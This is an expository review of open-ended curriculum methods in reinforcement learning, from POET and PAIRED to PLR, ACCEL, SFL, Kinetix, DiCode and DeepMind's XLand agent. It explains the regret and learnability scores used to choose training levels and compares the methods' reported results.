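Few studies have tested POET's walkers on unseen courses, partly because POET needs so much computation. Each of the 2019 runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and an Enhanced POET run took 12 days on 750. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020), which applied POET to games, noted that its dynamics were still largely unknown because so few people had experimented with it. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), where the walkers' bodies evolved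 too, POET's populations coped quite well with courses slightly different from their own. Populations trained by another method did best on the hardest courses, although they scored low on every course. Time limits kept POET from reaching very difficult courses in those runs.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) provides the closest comparison with a generalist. It introduced ACCEL, a method that edits levels to train a single generalist agent. The paper recreated the settings of six of the hardest courses that POET had solved in 2019 and tested ACCEL's walkers on 100 random layouts of each. Average success ranged from 0 to 12%. POET's walkers had an easier task because each had to master only one fixed layout. On a broader test of 1,000 random courses that all met the three difficulty criteria, ACCEL's walkers solved 12%, while walkers from two other single-agent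 methods solved 1% and 2%.

The ACCEL researchers argue that their walkers are more generally capable than POET's. The 80-course test makes this plausible, but they did not test POET's walkers on those courses, so there is no POET score to compare with the 12%. They left comparisons with populations of agents to future work because of the computation required.

Someone who wants to cross a new course with a POET population must first decide which walker to send. Pantè and colleagues point out that neither version of POET offers a clear way to apply what the population has learned to unseen tasks.

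### Environments written as code

Enhanced POET's generator can draw any landscape, but it cannot add a door, a monster or a new rule, as a language model can by writing program code. *LLM-POET* (2024) kept the POET algorithm and had a language model create the courses. Its main test compared a walker from the POET run with one that PPO had trained only on the same course. The difference shows how much a walker gains from moving between courses, but not whether it could handle an unfamiliar one.

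More recent systems evolve more than obstacle courses for walkers. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a two-player zero-sum game. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds environments for simulated agents with bodies, and the coding agent itself evolves. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) extends the approach to agents that work on the command line, and announces forthcoming results in which one model both builds the environments and learns from them.

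In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) trained a single agent, rather than a population of specialists, to play the game Craftax. Craftax generates a new world for each attempt, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and fights through ever deeper floors. Their system, DiCode, uses an openly available language model to write levels as Python programs. Each program sets the starting conditions and a goal, and can also change rules such as how much damage a blow does.

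Like POET, DiCode derives new levels from old ones. A level can become a parent if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time but succeeds less than a quarter of the time on every level derived from it. Among eligible parents, DiCode favours those with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, describes a new level in words, and then writes its code. One early level gave the agent workstations and plentiful resources for making iron armour. Once the agent did well there, the language model wrote a version without that help.

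Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds after two billion steps of training. DiCode's agents averaged 48.55 points. The best competitor, which had trained on a fresh random world each time, averaged 41.59. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15% for the next best method. They also defeated two late-game enemies, the gnome warrior in 15% of attempts and the gnome archer in 11%. The other methods' agents never defeated either.

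Variants of the system suggest that writing varied levels was not enough, and that the gain depended on fitting them to what the agent could already do. When the language model received no information about the agent or the parent level, the average fell to 41.12, about the same as training on random worlds. When it could choose goals but not change the worlds or rules, the average was 42.82. Choosing parents at random lowered the overall average by only about two points, but success against the two late enemies dropped below 1%.

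The test worlds were new, but they came from Craftax, the game DiCode was built to master, and ordinary Craftax worlds made up 20% of its training. The test therefore used the same generator as part of the training, though most of the training took place in worlds with altered conditions. The result shows that levels written as code can teach skills that carry over to the full game. Mitsides and colleagues did not test the agent on any other game, and a new domain would need its own interface between the language model and the game engine.

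## Mazes and physics puzzles chosen by what the agent can still learn

POET kept a course only if a walker scored between 50 and 300 on it. These hand-set limits suit only one body and one scoring system. From 2020 onwards, other researchers looked for a measure of a level's usefulness that would work in any environment and help train a single general agent. The two main candidates are regret and learnability. Most of the early tests used mazes, and a later one used tens of millions of physics puzzles.

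### Why a teacher that only wants failure builds impossible mazes

Researchers call the program that chooses the training levels the *teacher*. Dennis and colleagues used a neural network as the teacher. It builds each level on a grid with 13 by 13 free cells, placing the agent, then the exit, then up to 50 blocks one at a time. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction it is facing.

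In one version, *minimax* training, the teacher's reward rose as the agent's score fell. Such a teacher can most reliably succeed by walling in the exit, which keeps the agent's score at zero and leaves it nothing to learn from. Agents trained this way learned to solve mazes only about as long as those solved by agents trained on random levels.

The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose teacher could push on its joints. The researchers at first capped the pushes at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the minimax teacher drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

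A teacher that maximises regret has no reason to do this. For a level θ and a policy π with expected total reward U, regret is

Regret(π, θ) = max over π* of U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where π* ranges over all possible policies. On an impossible maze the best policy also scores zero, so the regret is zero. It is also close to zero on a maze the agent has mastered. Regret is high only where success is possible and the agent falls short.

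Because the agent is rewarded for speed, regret is higher on the easier of the mazes it can't solve. In these experiments, an agent that reached the exit after M of its T allowed steps earned 1 − 0.9M/T. Suppose T is 250 and the agent fails on two mazes, one with a 20-step solution and one with a 200-step solution. Its regret is 0.928 on the first and 0.28 on the second, so the teacher gains more by setting the first. Once the agent can solve that maze, the teacher must look for a harder one.

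### What the minimax-regret objective guarantees

The agent's side of this contest is to find the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible:

π ∈ argmin over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ).

This *minimax-regret* objective can favour a different policy from either random or minimax training. Suppose 100 points are achievable on each of five levels. Policy A earns 75 on every level, while policy B earns 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. Training on random levels favours B, which averages 80. Minimax regret favours A, whose regret is never more than 25, while B's reaches 100. Suppose instead there are two levels, where the best possible scores are 100 and 0. Policy C earns 0 on both, while policy D earns 100 and −1. Minimax training favours C because its worst score is 0 and D's is −1, but minimax regret favours D because its worst regret is 1 and C's is 100.

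Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax-regret policy, one whose worst-case regret is as small as possible, succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. First, rewards must fall into a success band and a failure band, each narrower than the gap between them. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's reward is always in the same band as the best possible reward, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that failed on a solvable level would have regret at least as large as the gap, so it could not be a minimax-regret policy.

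These conditions are hard to meet. With the speed bonus, success in the maze earns anything from about 0.1 to 1 and failure earns 0, so the success band is far wider than the gap between success and failure, and the theorem does not apply. The second condition can also fail, because two mazes may look identical from the starting cell but have exits in opposite directions, and an agent with little time may be unable to reach both.

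The agent must also reach a minimax-regret policy, and the proof that it does assumes that the teacher and the agent reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Neural networks that train against each other do not always reach one. Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers only levels that the teacher can build, so it does not cover a maze with a locked door if the teacher cannot place doors.

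### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

No one knows the best achievable score on a newly built maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second learner, in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The teacher builds a maze, and two agents attempt it several times each. The *protagonist* is the agent the researchers want to train, and the *antagonist* is allied with the teacher. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, so the teacher gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve.

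As the protagonist improved, the teacher built mazes with more blocks and longer routes. The researchers then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per maze across five training runs. PAIRED's agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and one called Maze in 18%. Minimax agents solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

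Later comparisons were less favourable to PAIRED. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (the ACCEL paper), agents trained by domain randomisation succeeded in 62% of attempts across 12 test mazes, compared with 39% for PAIRED's agents. The newer random generator drew the number of blocks from 0 to 60, which gave agents some nearly empty mazes early in training. Training length also differed, so the reason for the reversal is uncertain.

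One weakness of PAIRED is that the teacher must also learn by trial and error, and it gets feedback on a maze only after placing dozens of objects. It also changes slowly, while the protagonist's weak spots may change quickly. When Dennis and colleagues let the teacher fill the grid cell by cell, the routes through the mazes the agents solved averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version they kept. They suspect that an untrained teacher of that kind mostly built impossible mazes, which gave neither agent anything to learn from.

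Comparison with the antagonist is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent can still learn. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applied PAIRED to a car-racing game and found that the teacher often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The measured difference between the two agents was large on these tracks, but there was little to learn from them.

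### Replaying the useful levels

A teacher can choose levels without building them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) left the generator unchanged and adjusted how often the agent returned to levels it had already seen. The method, PLR, works with any generator that can recreate a level from its seed.

PLR finds useful levels from the agent's own predictions. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a *value function* V, which predicts how much reward is still to come. At each step t, the prediction error is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward just received, s is the state of the game and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. PLR scores a level by the average size of these errors over the latest attempt:

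S = (1/T) Σₜ |Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ|.

The inner sum adds up the errors from step t to the end of the attempt, and λ controls how much the later ones count. The errors are small on levels the agent can't solve, because it soon learns to predict no reward, and on levels it has mastered, because it correctly predicts success. They should be largest on levels that it solves only some of the time.

PLR ranks the levels by score and makes the chance of a replay depend on 1/rank. In the simplest setting, three levels would get 55%, 27% and 18% of the replays chosen this way. But a score may be out of date, because the agent may have changed since it last played the level. PLR therefore reserves a share of replays for levels the agent hasn't played recently, favouring those it played longest ago. Mitsides and colleagues use the same mixture to decide which of DiCode's programs the Craftax agent should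 revisit.

On Procgen, with the usual 200 easy training levels, PLR significantly improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games. Combined with a leading data-augmentation method, it scored over 76% higher than standard training. Both groups of agents had the same 200 levels available, so PLR changed only the order of practice.

The original PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues supplied one by treating PLR as a game between the agent and two teachers, one that picks levels with high regret and another that picks at random. If a share p of training is on high-regret levels and scores lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the lowest possible.

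If scores run from 0 to 1 and half the training levels are random, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. It shrinks to 0.2 when 90% of the levels have high regret, and to zero when all of them do. This led to *robust PLR*, in which the agent still plays random levels so that the teacher can score them, but trains only on replays. This can make the agent more robust, even though it learns from less of its experience.

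Robust PLR also replaced the original score with estimates of regret. *Positive value loss* counts only the errors in which the agent did better than it had predicted. *MaxMC* takes the highest score the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts the agent's predictions. Neither estimate uses the score that the best possible policy would get. If an agent has never solved a maze and predicts that it will fail, MaxMC gives that maze a regret of about zero, even if a slightly better agent could solve it.

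### ACCEL: small edits to useful levels

PLR can replay only levels that the random generator has produced, and randomly placed blocks rarely form long corridors. ACCEL also edits useful levels. After the agent trains on a high-regret maze, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the exit, then runs the agent on the new maze without training it. It keeps the new maze if the estimated regret is high. ACCEL can start from an empty room and turn it into a structured maze over dozens of edits.

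This assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so that editing a useful level produces another useful one. The assumption is plausible for most single-block edits, but one added block can seal the only route to the exit. The edited maze would then have no regret, and ACCEL would discard it.

The following success rates come from the ACCEL paper. Each figure averages five training runs with 100 attempts per maze.

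| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of 12 test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax teacher | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| PAIRED | 45% | 2% | 39% |
| Domain randomisation | 45% | 43% | 62% |
| Robust PLR | 55% | 54% | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 97% | 52% | 88% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 86% | 72% | 90% |

The PAIRED and minimax figures come from earlier runs with about 250 million steps of experience, while the other agents had about 350 million. Results on single mazes also varied widely between runs. On Maze, the standard error was more than 20 percentage points for three of the four newer rows, so the overall average is more informative.

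ACCEL's agents also coped best with much larger mazes. On randomly generated mazes of 51 by 51 cells, they succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust PLR, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping to the wall on one side until they reached the exit. This rule works in any maze whose walls all connect, whatever its size, so these agents had learned more than habits that suit the training grid. However, their success rate fell to 7 to 8% on mazes of 101 by 101 cells, where the others succeeded 4% of the time.

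To check that the edits mattered, the researchers replaced them with an equal number of extra random mazes. The agents then did worse than those trained with robust PLR. An editor that learned which changes to make did worse than random edits. A small edit can change the route through a maze while leaving it looking much the same, which may keep the agent from memorising a single solution.

ACCEL had trouble with grids where the agent had to avoid deadly lava. On a human-designed lava level, it succeeded in 5% of attempts, the same as one version of domain randomisation. Editing levels can also reduce their variety. When ACCEL kept a smaller store of levels and added no new random ones, more of its highest-scoring levels descended from just ten originals.

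### What the regret estimates measure in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods pick the levels they are meant to. Their main test bed, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that uses laser range readings to steer around obstacles to a goal. For an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across its success rates and compared each level's estimated regret with how often the agent solved it.

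MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. On the levels these methods stored for training, PLR's agents already succeeded 84 to 85% of the time on average, and ACCEL's agents succeeded 94 to 97% of the time.

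Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is at fault. The robot sees only its surroundings, so it can't predict well whether it will reach the goal, and both estimates depend on that prediction. Suppose it solves a level 95% of the time but predicts a score of only 0.5. If its best score on that level is 1, the MaxMC estimate of regret is about 0.5, while the true regret is about 0.05.

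True regret worked much better. For JaxNav, the researchers could check which levels were solvable, so they trained an agent with an idealised teacher that considered only solvable levels and preferred those with the highest failure rate. This agent did about as well as one trained with the best practical method in the study. This suggests that regret is a sound way to choose levels in this setting, and that the problem is probably inaccurate estimates of it. Without the solvability check, preferring levels with the highest failure rate worked badly because it favoured impossible levels.

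### Choosing levels by learnability

*No Regrets* addresses this by measuring success directly. A level that the agent solves with probability p has learnability p(1 − p). The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on that level.

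Take three mazes that the agent solves 0%, 50% and 95% of the time:

| Success rate | Learnability | True regret, if the maze is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.05 |

These figures assume a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the training set has room for one maze, the teacher chooses the second, which has the highest possible learnability. If there is room for two, it adds the third. It never chooses the first, whether that maze is impossible or just too hard for now. A teacher that knew the exact regret would choose the first maze if it were solvable, although an agent that never succeeds there may have no reward to learn from.

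*Sampling for Learnability* (SFL) applies this rule to large batches of levels. In the maze experiments, it generates 25,000 random mazes, lets the current agent attempt them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 100 updates on an equal mix of these and new random mazes. SFL then tests a new batch, because the useful levels change as the agent learns.

Useful levels were rare. Among the random levels SFL examined, the agent's median success rate was 99% and the average learnability was 0.01. The levels SFL selected had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

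Part of the benefit comes from leaving out mastered and impossible levels. When Rutherford and colleagues gave every level in between the same score, agents did worse than with p(1 − p) but still better than with PLR or ACCEL. The score also didn't need to peak at exactly a 50% success rate. A peak at 60% worked slightly better, while a peak at 99% worked poorly.

SFL suits tasks where an attempt either succeeds or fails and luck plays no part. If a coin toss decided whether the agent won a level, the level would keep the maximum learnability of 0.25 for ever, but the agent would learn nothing from it, just as it learns nothing from the television that keeps showing noise. SFL also needs enough attempts to estimate the success rate p. If a maze has a true success rate of 5%, four attempts will all fail 81% of the time, and SFL will then treat the maze as impossible.

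### Hand-made mazes and the worst-case test

On hand-made mazes, SFL did not repeat the large gains reported for ACCEL. When Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods on a common set, most performed about equally, and domain randomisation was competitive. They had tuned the learning algorithm for domain randomisation before using the same settings for every method. Some of the earlier advantage may have come from comparison with a baseline that had poorer settings.

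The researchers also argue that a handful of hand-made mazes is an arbitrary test, and a poor way to check a method meant to handle the worst cases. They instead sample 10,000 random levels known to be solvable and let the agent attempt each one ten times. They then take the worst α% of levels for that agent, run the agent on them again, and report the average success rate. The second run is needed because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck. Statisticians call this kind of measure *conditional value at risk*.

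When α is 100%, the measure is the ordinary average over all the levels, and the methods scored about the same on the mazes and with a single robot. As α shrank, SFL did better than the other methods. Most levels were easy enough for all the methods, but SFL's agents had fewer serious weaknesses. Halving the maximum number of walls in the maze made the methods almost indistinguishable. With four robots that had to avoid one another, SFL did clearly better on both random and hand-made levels.

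The worst-case test is more demanding than an average, but its levels still come from the generator used in training, so it is also useful to test agents on hand-made mazes.

### Kinetix: the same idea across physics puzzles

In every level of these maze experiments, the agent has to find an exit. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used a generator with far more variety. Its two-dimensional world contains circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster in the level, and must make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch a red one. Depending on how the parts fit together, this can mean walking, grasping, landing a spacecraft or playing pinball.

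The generator adds shapes at random, either free or attached to others, and ensures that the agent has something to control. It discards levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, a filter borrowed from DeepMind's XLand project. It cannot detect impossible levels, so the curriculum, SFL, has to filter them out. SFL repeatedly tests the agent on 12,288 random levels and trains it on the 1,024 with the highest learnability.

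Matthews and colleagues trained agents for five billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-made levels, which they divided into small, medium and large by number of parts. In principle the generator could have produced any of these levels, but the agents did not train on them.

The agent solved most of the small hand-made levels zero-shot, and a number of the medium ones. Its success on the large hand-made levels rose slowly and unevenly, while its success on random large levels rose steadily, so getting better at generated levels brought much less improvement on hand-made ones. On some hand-made levels, performance fell as training went on.

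SFL did better than domain randomisation at every level size, while PLR and ACCEL did not significantly improve on domain randomisation for medium or large levels. Agents trained with domain randomisation on large levels did worse on the hand-made levels than an agent acting at random. Matthews and colleagues suggest that larger random levels are more likely to be impossible, which leaves less useful practice. That would explain slow learning, but it doesn't fully explain why the agents did worse than random play. They may have learned habits that suited random levels but hurt their performance on others.

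Another test suggests that the agent had learned something general about movement. The researchers placed a jointed body in the middle of a level and the target out of reach above it, so the best the agent could do was move the body underneath it. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, and a little less well with a snake. Across 2,000 randomly assembled bodies, the body's position still correlated with the target's, though more weakly.

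### What the general agent gains from further practice

The general agent was more impressive as a starting point for further training. Matthews and colleagues took an agent trained on random medium levels, trained it further on each large hand-made level in turn, and compared it with new agents trained only on that level. The experienced agent generally learned faster and reached higher success rates. It became competent at difficult versions of two standard walking and hopping tasks, neither of which it could solve zero-shot and which the new agents could not solve consistently. Exceptions included a level with a thruster and large obstacles, where the experienced agent learned more slowly than a new one.

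The Car-Ramp level shows how earlier practice can help. The agent must drive a car across a gap, but first has to reverse away from the target to gain speed. Reversing reduces its reward, because it normally earns a little for getting closer. New agents trained on this level for a billion steps and never reached the target. A general agent that had trained on random large levels reached it about 5% of the time without any practice on Car-Ramp. Further training built on those occasional successes, and the agent soon solved the level reliably.

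This resembles POET's detours, since practice elsewhere taught the agent a behaviour that direct training discouraged. However, the researchers found only 2 of the 74 levels where a general agent mastered something that direct training could not, and the Car-Ramp result comes from a single pre-trained agent. In another single run, an agent that moved from small random levels to medium ones and back again lost some of its skill on the hand-made medium levels, so a generator that covers many skills does not ensure that the agent keeps them all.

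### How much a curriculum adds to scale

A curriculum should be compared with using the same computing resources to train longer on random levels. With the settings Rutherford and colleagues used for mazes, SFL has the agent play about 50 million steps to choose levels for every 6.6 million steps of training. Yet in a timed comparison, selection took 2.2 seconds and training took 35, because the graphics processor ran thousands of mazes at once and the network did not have to learn from them. A whole run took about 28 minutes with either SFL or domain randomisation. In a slower simulator, or with a physical robot, selection could take longer than training.

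Robust PLR takes longer to run because it collects experience that it doesn't train on. In JaxNav it took 84 minutes, about twice as long as domain randomisation, which could have done about twice as much training in the same time. Comparisons that count only updates to the agent's network leave out this difference.

Whether level selection is worthwhile depends largely on how often random generation produces useful levels. In mazes with few walls, a well-tuned agent gets enough suitable practice from random levels, and a curriculum adds little. In Kinetix's large levels, most random levels are useless, and selection helps substantially. If the generator hardly ever produces a structure the agent needs, selection alone is not enough, and the teacher needs another way to create that structure, such as ACCEL's edits or DiCode's programs.

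More training helps too. When Matthews and colleagues continued one run on large levels beyond five billion steps, success kept rising on random levels and tended upwards on the hand-made ones. That run used SFL to select levels, so it shows that selection and more training can work together, but not what more training would achieve without selection.

Craftax offers a more direct comparison. DiCode's agents outscored agents that had trained on fresh random worlds for the same number of steps, although DiCode also has to run a language model to write its levels. The curriculum may teach skills that random worlds never would, or it may just teach them sooner. Only DiCode's agents defeated certain enemies, which suggests the first explanation, but agents trained on random worlds might also reach and defeat them with much more practice. To find out, researchers would need to train those agents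 until their scores stopped rising.

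## XLand and AdA: one agent across a space of 3D games

In Kinetix the shapes changed from level to level, but the agent always had to bring a green shape into contact with a blue one. Three years earlier, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built XLand, a space of three-dimensional games in which the goal, the landscape and the other players all change. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand and a single agent trained to play across it. In 2023 a second DeepMind team added hidden rules to the games and trained an agent called AdA to work them out within a few attempts.

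### A task as a world, goals and co-players

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. The world is a landscape of tiles on several levels, with ramps between them and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. There are up to three players, each with a gadget that can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or another player from the world for three seconds. The agent sees a small first-person image and a coded description of its own goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

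Goals are built from four simple relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their negations. Stooke and colleagues join relations with "and" to form an option, and join options with "or" to form a goal. One of their examples gives the agent two ways to earn reward:

(hold a purple sphere **and** be near a yellow sphere) **or** (be near a yellow sphere **and** see an opponent **and** the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere).

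The agent earns 1 on every time step at which all the relations in at least one option hold, and otherwise 0. If φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when relation j of option i holds in state s, and 0 when it does not, the reward is

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s).

A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so no agent can earn more than 900. An agent that spends 200 steps fetching the purple sphere and carrying it to the yellow one, and then stands still, earns 700.

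Some familiar games need only one relation per player. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to avoid being seen.

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes, and that the relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. These figures overstate the variety, because a game about a purple sphere and the same game about a yellow one count separately. Training covers only a tiny part of the space. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which combined into 3.4 million tasks.

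Purely random sampling would have missed some interesting worlds and games. Random goals almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the generator edits a game's goals step by step until it is about as competitive as the researchers want. To get worlds that are hard to navigate, they started with an open room and repeatedly altered it while training an agent to reach a yellow object. They kept an altered world if the agent succeeded in at least 1 but fewer than 50 of 100 attempts. The procedure resembles POET's, except that it trains one agent instead of a population of specialists. The resulting worlds formed the basis for both training and evaluation.

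### Three nested loops

Training the XLand agent involves three processes that run at different speeds. The fastest is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's neural network every few seconds. The network separately estimates the reward the agent would collect by pursuing each option of its goal, and the agent can switch to an option that looks better than its current plan. In one recorded game, the agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The network's estimate for another option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead. The network has a built-in place for each option, which makes such switching easier.

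Over hours, a second loop changes which tasks the agents train on. Several agents train side by side, each with its own filter for accepting or rejecting new tasks. The program regularly compares the agents on a separate validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs. If one agent clearly does better than another, the program copies the better agent's network and filter settings over the weaker one's and randomly changes some of the settings. With this method, called *population-based training*, the rule for choosing tasks evolves along with the agents, whereas the adaptive rule in the 2018 arcade experiments stayed the same.

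The slowest loop takes days and replaces the whole population with a new generation. For their first four billion steps, the new agents learn partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joins the pool of co-players, so later generations face stronger opponents. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations. In the first two, they rewarded agents for satisfying a goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again. This encouraged agents to interact with the world. The normal reward can discourage interaction, because an agent that moves things may lose a reward it is already collecting.

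### Accepting or rejecting a task after ten trials

To decide whether a task is worth training on, the program has the agent play it ten times, and has a policy that acts at random play it ten times as well. The task enters training only if it meets three conditions, which Stooke and colleagues illustrate with these numbers:

- the random policy averages less than 5 points;
- the agent beats the random policy by more than 2 points with an estimated probability above 0.9;
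- the agent scores more than 450 points with an estimated probability below 0.1.

Ten trials can only give estimates in steps of 0.1. The agent must therefore beat the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten trials, and must never exceed 450, half the maximum. Here is how the filter would treat four invented tasks:

| Task | Random policy | Agent's ten scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
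| A | Averages 12 | All between 150 and 300 | Reject, because random play earns too much |
| B | Always 0 | Four scores of 0, six between 80 and 200 | Reject, because the agent sometimes gets nothing |
| C | Always 0 | All between 30 and 260 | Accept |
| D | Always 0 | Nine between 300 and 440, one of 520 | Reject, because the agent already does well |

Task B shows how this filter differs from learnability. If any reward counts as success, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, so the task's learnability is 0.24, almost the maximum. The filter still rejects it and favours tasks where the agent reliably earns some reward but could earn more by finishing sooner. This preference makes some sense in XLand, where the score depends on how long the goal holds. The thresholds here are only examples, since each agent had its own and population-based training could loosen or tighten them.

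The accepted tasks became harder in several ways that no one had specified. From the third generation on, the co-players were stronger, the games were more competitive, and the goals offered fewer options. The agent also had to change more relations before it could earn any reward.

### A score that can exceed 100%

Some XLand tasks allow nearly 900 points and others only a few, so a plain average would mostly reflect the tasks with high maximum scores. It could also hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. The worst score is also a poor measure, because a single impossible task would keep it at zero however much the agent improved on the others.

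Stooke and colleagues instead divide the agent's score by a reference score. This is the best score that a mixture of already trained agents can secure on the same goal against the least favourable co-players. They report percentiles of these normalised scores. A 10th-percentile score of 82% means the agent earned at least 82% of the reference score on 90% of the games.

The reference is the best result from a particular set of agents, which may be well below the best possible. If their best result is 300 points and a new agent earns 336, the new agent scores 112%. If it then joins the reference set, the reference rises to 336 and its own score falls to 100%, even though it plays exactly as before. The reference set grew with every generation on the validation tasks but stayed fixed on the test tasks so that generations could be compared. A test score above 100% therefore means that the agent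 beat a set of earlier agents, many of them trained on simpler versions of the tasks.

Percentiles also affected which agents survived, because population-based training compared agents at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles in the later generations. An agent therefore could not make up for failing many games by excelling at others. For example, an agent that excelled at just under half the games and scored zero on the rest would have a median of zero.

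### Results on generated tasks

The test set contains 1,678 world-game pairs. The agent plays each pair with each of seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player does nothing, one acts at random, and the others are trained agents. The games are spread evenly from cooperative to competitive. Each goal has at most three options, and each option has at most three relations.

To keep the test tasks separate, the program rejected any training world or game that also appeared in the test or validation set. It also rejected copies of a game that differed only in the colours of the objects. The test and validation sets shared no worlds or games. A test game could still closely resemble a training game, for instance by using the same relations in a different combination.

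| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The first row is a low bar, since the agent can meet it with one rewarded step out of 900. The 10th percentile is more informative. Its rise from 23% to 82% shows that the agent went from barely succeeding to playing competently even on most of its weaker tasks.

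Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of tasks on which the agent earned no reward and judged them all impossible, even for a person. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which an uncooperative player never has to do. In one other task, a rare physics fault put the target out of reach. The judgement seems reasonable for these co-players, but it excludes the one category of task that depends on influencing someone else. The agent also failed to influence another player in a hand-made task where doing so was possible.

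Filtering tasks made a large difference. In an experiment modelled on the third generation, with agents trained for 20 billion steps, removing the filter lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, while removing population-based training lowered it by about 20%. The filter mattered even more early in training. An agent starting from scratch with neither the filter nor the do-and-undo reward learned nothing useful.

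### Hand-made tasks and further training

The researchers also made 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept them all out of training. The final agent earned some reward in 36 of them. It averaged 585 points across all 42, at least 65% of what the best possible policy could earn. At least one success was easy, because the task rewards the agent for staying where it starts.

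The agent failed completely on the other six. In three it had to lead another player somewhere. In the easiest of these, the other player followed the agent everywhere, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor. In two others it had to use objects to reach a higher floor or cross a wide gap, and in the last it could see a cube but had no direct route to it.

The results on tool use are mixed. In one recorded game, the agent stood below a purple pyramid with no ramp in sight, a situation that never arose in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind notes that such behaviour often looks accidental but occurs consistently. Yet the agent earned no reward on the hand-made climbing task, which requires much the same behaviour, and it failed when it needed several ramps.

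Further practice helped a great deal. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about half an hour, on each of several hand-made tasks, and compared it with a new agent that had only that training. The percentages below are of a score of 900, which even a perfect agent could not quite reach.

| Agent | Average share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| New agent, trained only on the task | 9% |
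| XLand agent, without practice on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent, after half an hour of practice | 77% |

The new agent earned nothing on most of the tasks. With practice, the experienced agent also learned to lead the follower to the right floor. As with Kinetix, broad training was more useful as a starting point than the zero-shot scores suggest. But that training took some 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as the experienced agent needed for each new task.

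### How far "generally capable" goes

The paper's title calls these agents generally capable, and there is good evidence for this within XLand. A single network handles games with different goals, landscapes and opponents, while the Procgen experiments normally trained a separate agent for each game. The agent also adapted when the researchers changed its goal during play, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple test tasks, it did about as well after the change as an agent starting afresh with the new goal.

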